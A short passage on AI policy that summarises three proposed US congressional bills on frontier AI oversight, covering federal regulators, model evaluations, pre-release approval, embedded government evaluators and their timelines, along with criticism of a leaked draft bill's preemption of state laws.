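Three proposals in the US Congress would go further on oversight. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. A draft bill leaked from Anthropic, a variation on one of the three, the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden many state laws. For that reason, Mowshowitz doubts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that it would have been better than no bill.

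The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. That could give a regulator a reason to ask for gold scores, but only after most of the training was done. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would add the most. It would place government evaluators inside companies, where they could ask for checkpoints and intervention records during a run. As Transformer describes them, none of the three specifically requires training curves. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, any report on a run before mid-2028 would probably have to be voluntary.
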